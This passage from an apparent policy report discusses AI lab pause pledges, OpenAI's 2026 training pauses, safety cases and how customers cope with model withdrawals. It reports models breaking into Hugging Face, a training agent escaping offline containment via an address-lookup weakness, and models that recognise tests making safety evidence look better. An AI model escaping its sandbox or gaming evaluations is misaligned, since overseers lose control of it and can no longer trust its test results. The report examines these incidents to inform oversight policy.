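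Critics reply that the old pledge set a fixed line, and that without one, risks can grow in small steps, none of them large enough to cause alarm. Anthropic has also released itself from the pledge under the conditions it was meant for. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause without losing it, so a promise to pause adds most when a rival is close. Such a promise is the advance commitment described in the first section, made before the developer knows what it would lose by stopping. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but in that case the pledge was never much of a safeguard, and outsiders were wrong to rely on it.

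OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that a laboratory can pause for a few weeks under competitive pressure.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back for longer | It had put new safety and security requirements in place |
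| Announced 25 September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| By 17 November | Resumed that training | It had cut off the models' internet access |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the August announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement, and says it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about what a laboratory would do if the repair took a year.

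The September incident also shows how much time a human decision can take. An agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but Mint reported that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. An automatic stop would have been easier to justify here than for a model in public use. No customer depended on the run, and engineers can usually restart training from a saved copy, so a false alarm would have wasted little more than some computing time.

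In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Nuclear operators and railways have long used them. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before training could continue, whereas under a pause pledge training continues until somebody finds them inadequate. A legal requirement would also solve the problem in the first table, because neither laboratory would lose customers by stopping alone.

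Much would depend on who judges the safety case. A developer that approves its own has the same incentives as one that sets its own pass mark. The developer also chooses which evidence to include, and a model that recognises tests can make that evidence look better than it is, so an outside reviewer would need enough access to run new tests.

### What happens to customers who built on the model

OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

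Customers who build software on a model can protect themselves from such changes by using a pinned version, a dated copy that the provider promises not to change. They test their product on that copy and move to a newer one when they are ready. Pinning works well for routine updates, which a provider can announce months ahead, but it can't protect customers when the provider finds a dangerous fault in the pinned version itself. Letting them keep using that version leaves the suspension incomplete, but if the provider withdraws it, they may have to switch within hours. A provider can at least tell customers beforehand which faults would cancel the usual notice period.

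Some services automatically switch to a fallback model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an example from a comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 122 professional tasks. The leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's results, or about 7%, because those tasks had used a fallback model. Ordinary customers may see a much higher or lower share, depending on their requests. Automatic fallback keeps a product running, but customers who chose and tested one model then receive some of their answers from another. They need a record of which model produced each answer to trace a sudden rise in errors to the switch.

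A replacement model can cause trouble even if it is as accurate as the old one. Suppose a company uses a model to read insurance claims, and the old and new models each get 950 of 1,000 test claims right. If only 20 of their 50 errors are the same, the new model gets 30 claims wrong that the old one got right. Staff have learned which kinds of claim to check by hand, but the new errors may be in claims they normally trust. Average scores don't reveal this, so the company has to compare the two models claim by claim, ideally before it needs the replacement.

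An outage can also last much longer than the GPT-4o rollback. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026. Customers need a substitute whether the supplier stopped the model after a failed test or for some other reason, so the length of an outage matters more to them than its cause. Those who had kept their previous model working could return to it, but those who had launched a product that only the new model could run had no fallback.

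A customer can keep a second model ready by sending it a small share of real work all year and checking the results. Suppose this adds 5% to an annual model bill of B, and the main model's work is worth V a year. An 18-day outage would lose 4.9% of V. If the chance of such an outage is one in five each year, the expected loss is about 1% of V, so the standby is worthwhile when V is more than about five times B. This condition is easy to meet for a product that depends on the model for its revenue, but hard to meet for an internal tool that saves staff a few minutes a day. The calculation assumes that the standby can take over all the work, even when many other customers are switching to it too.
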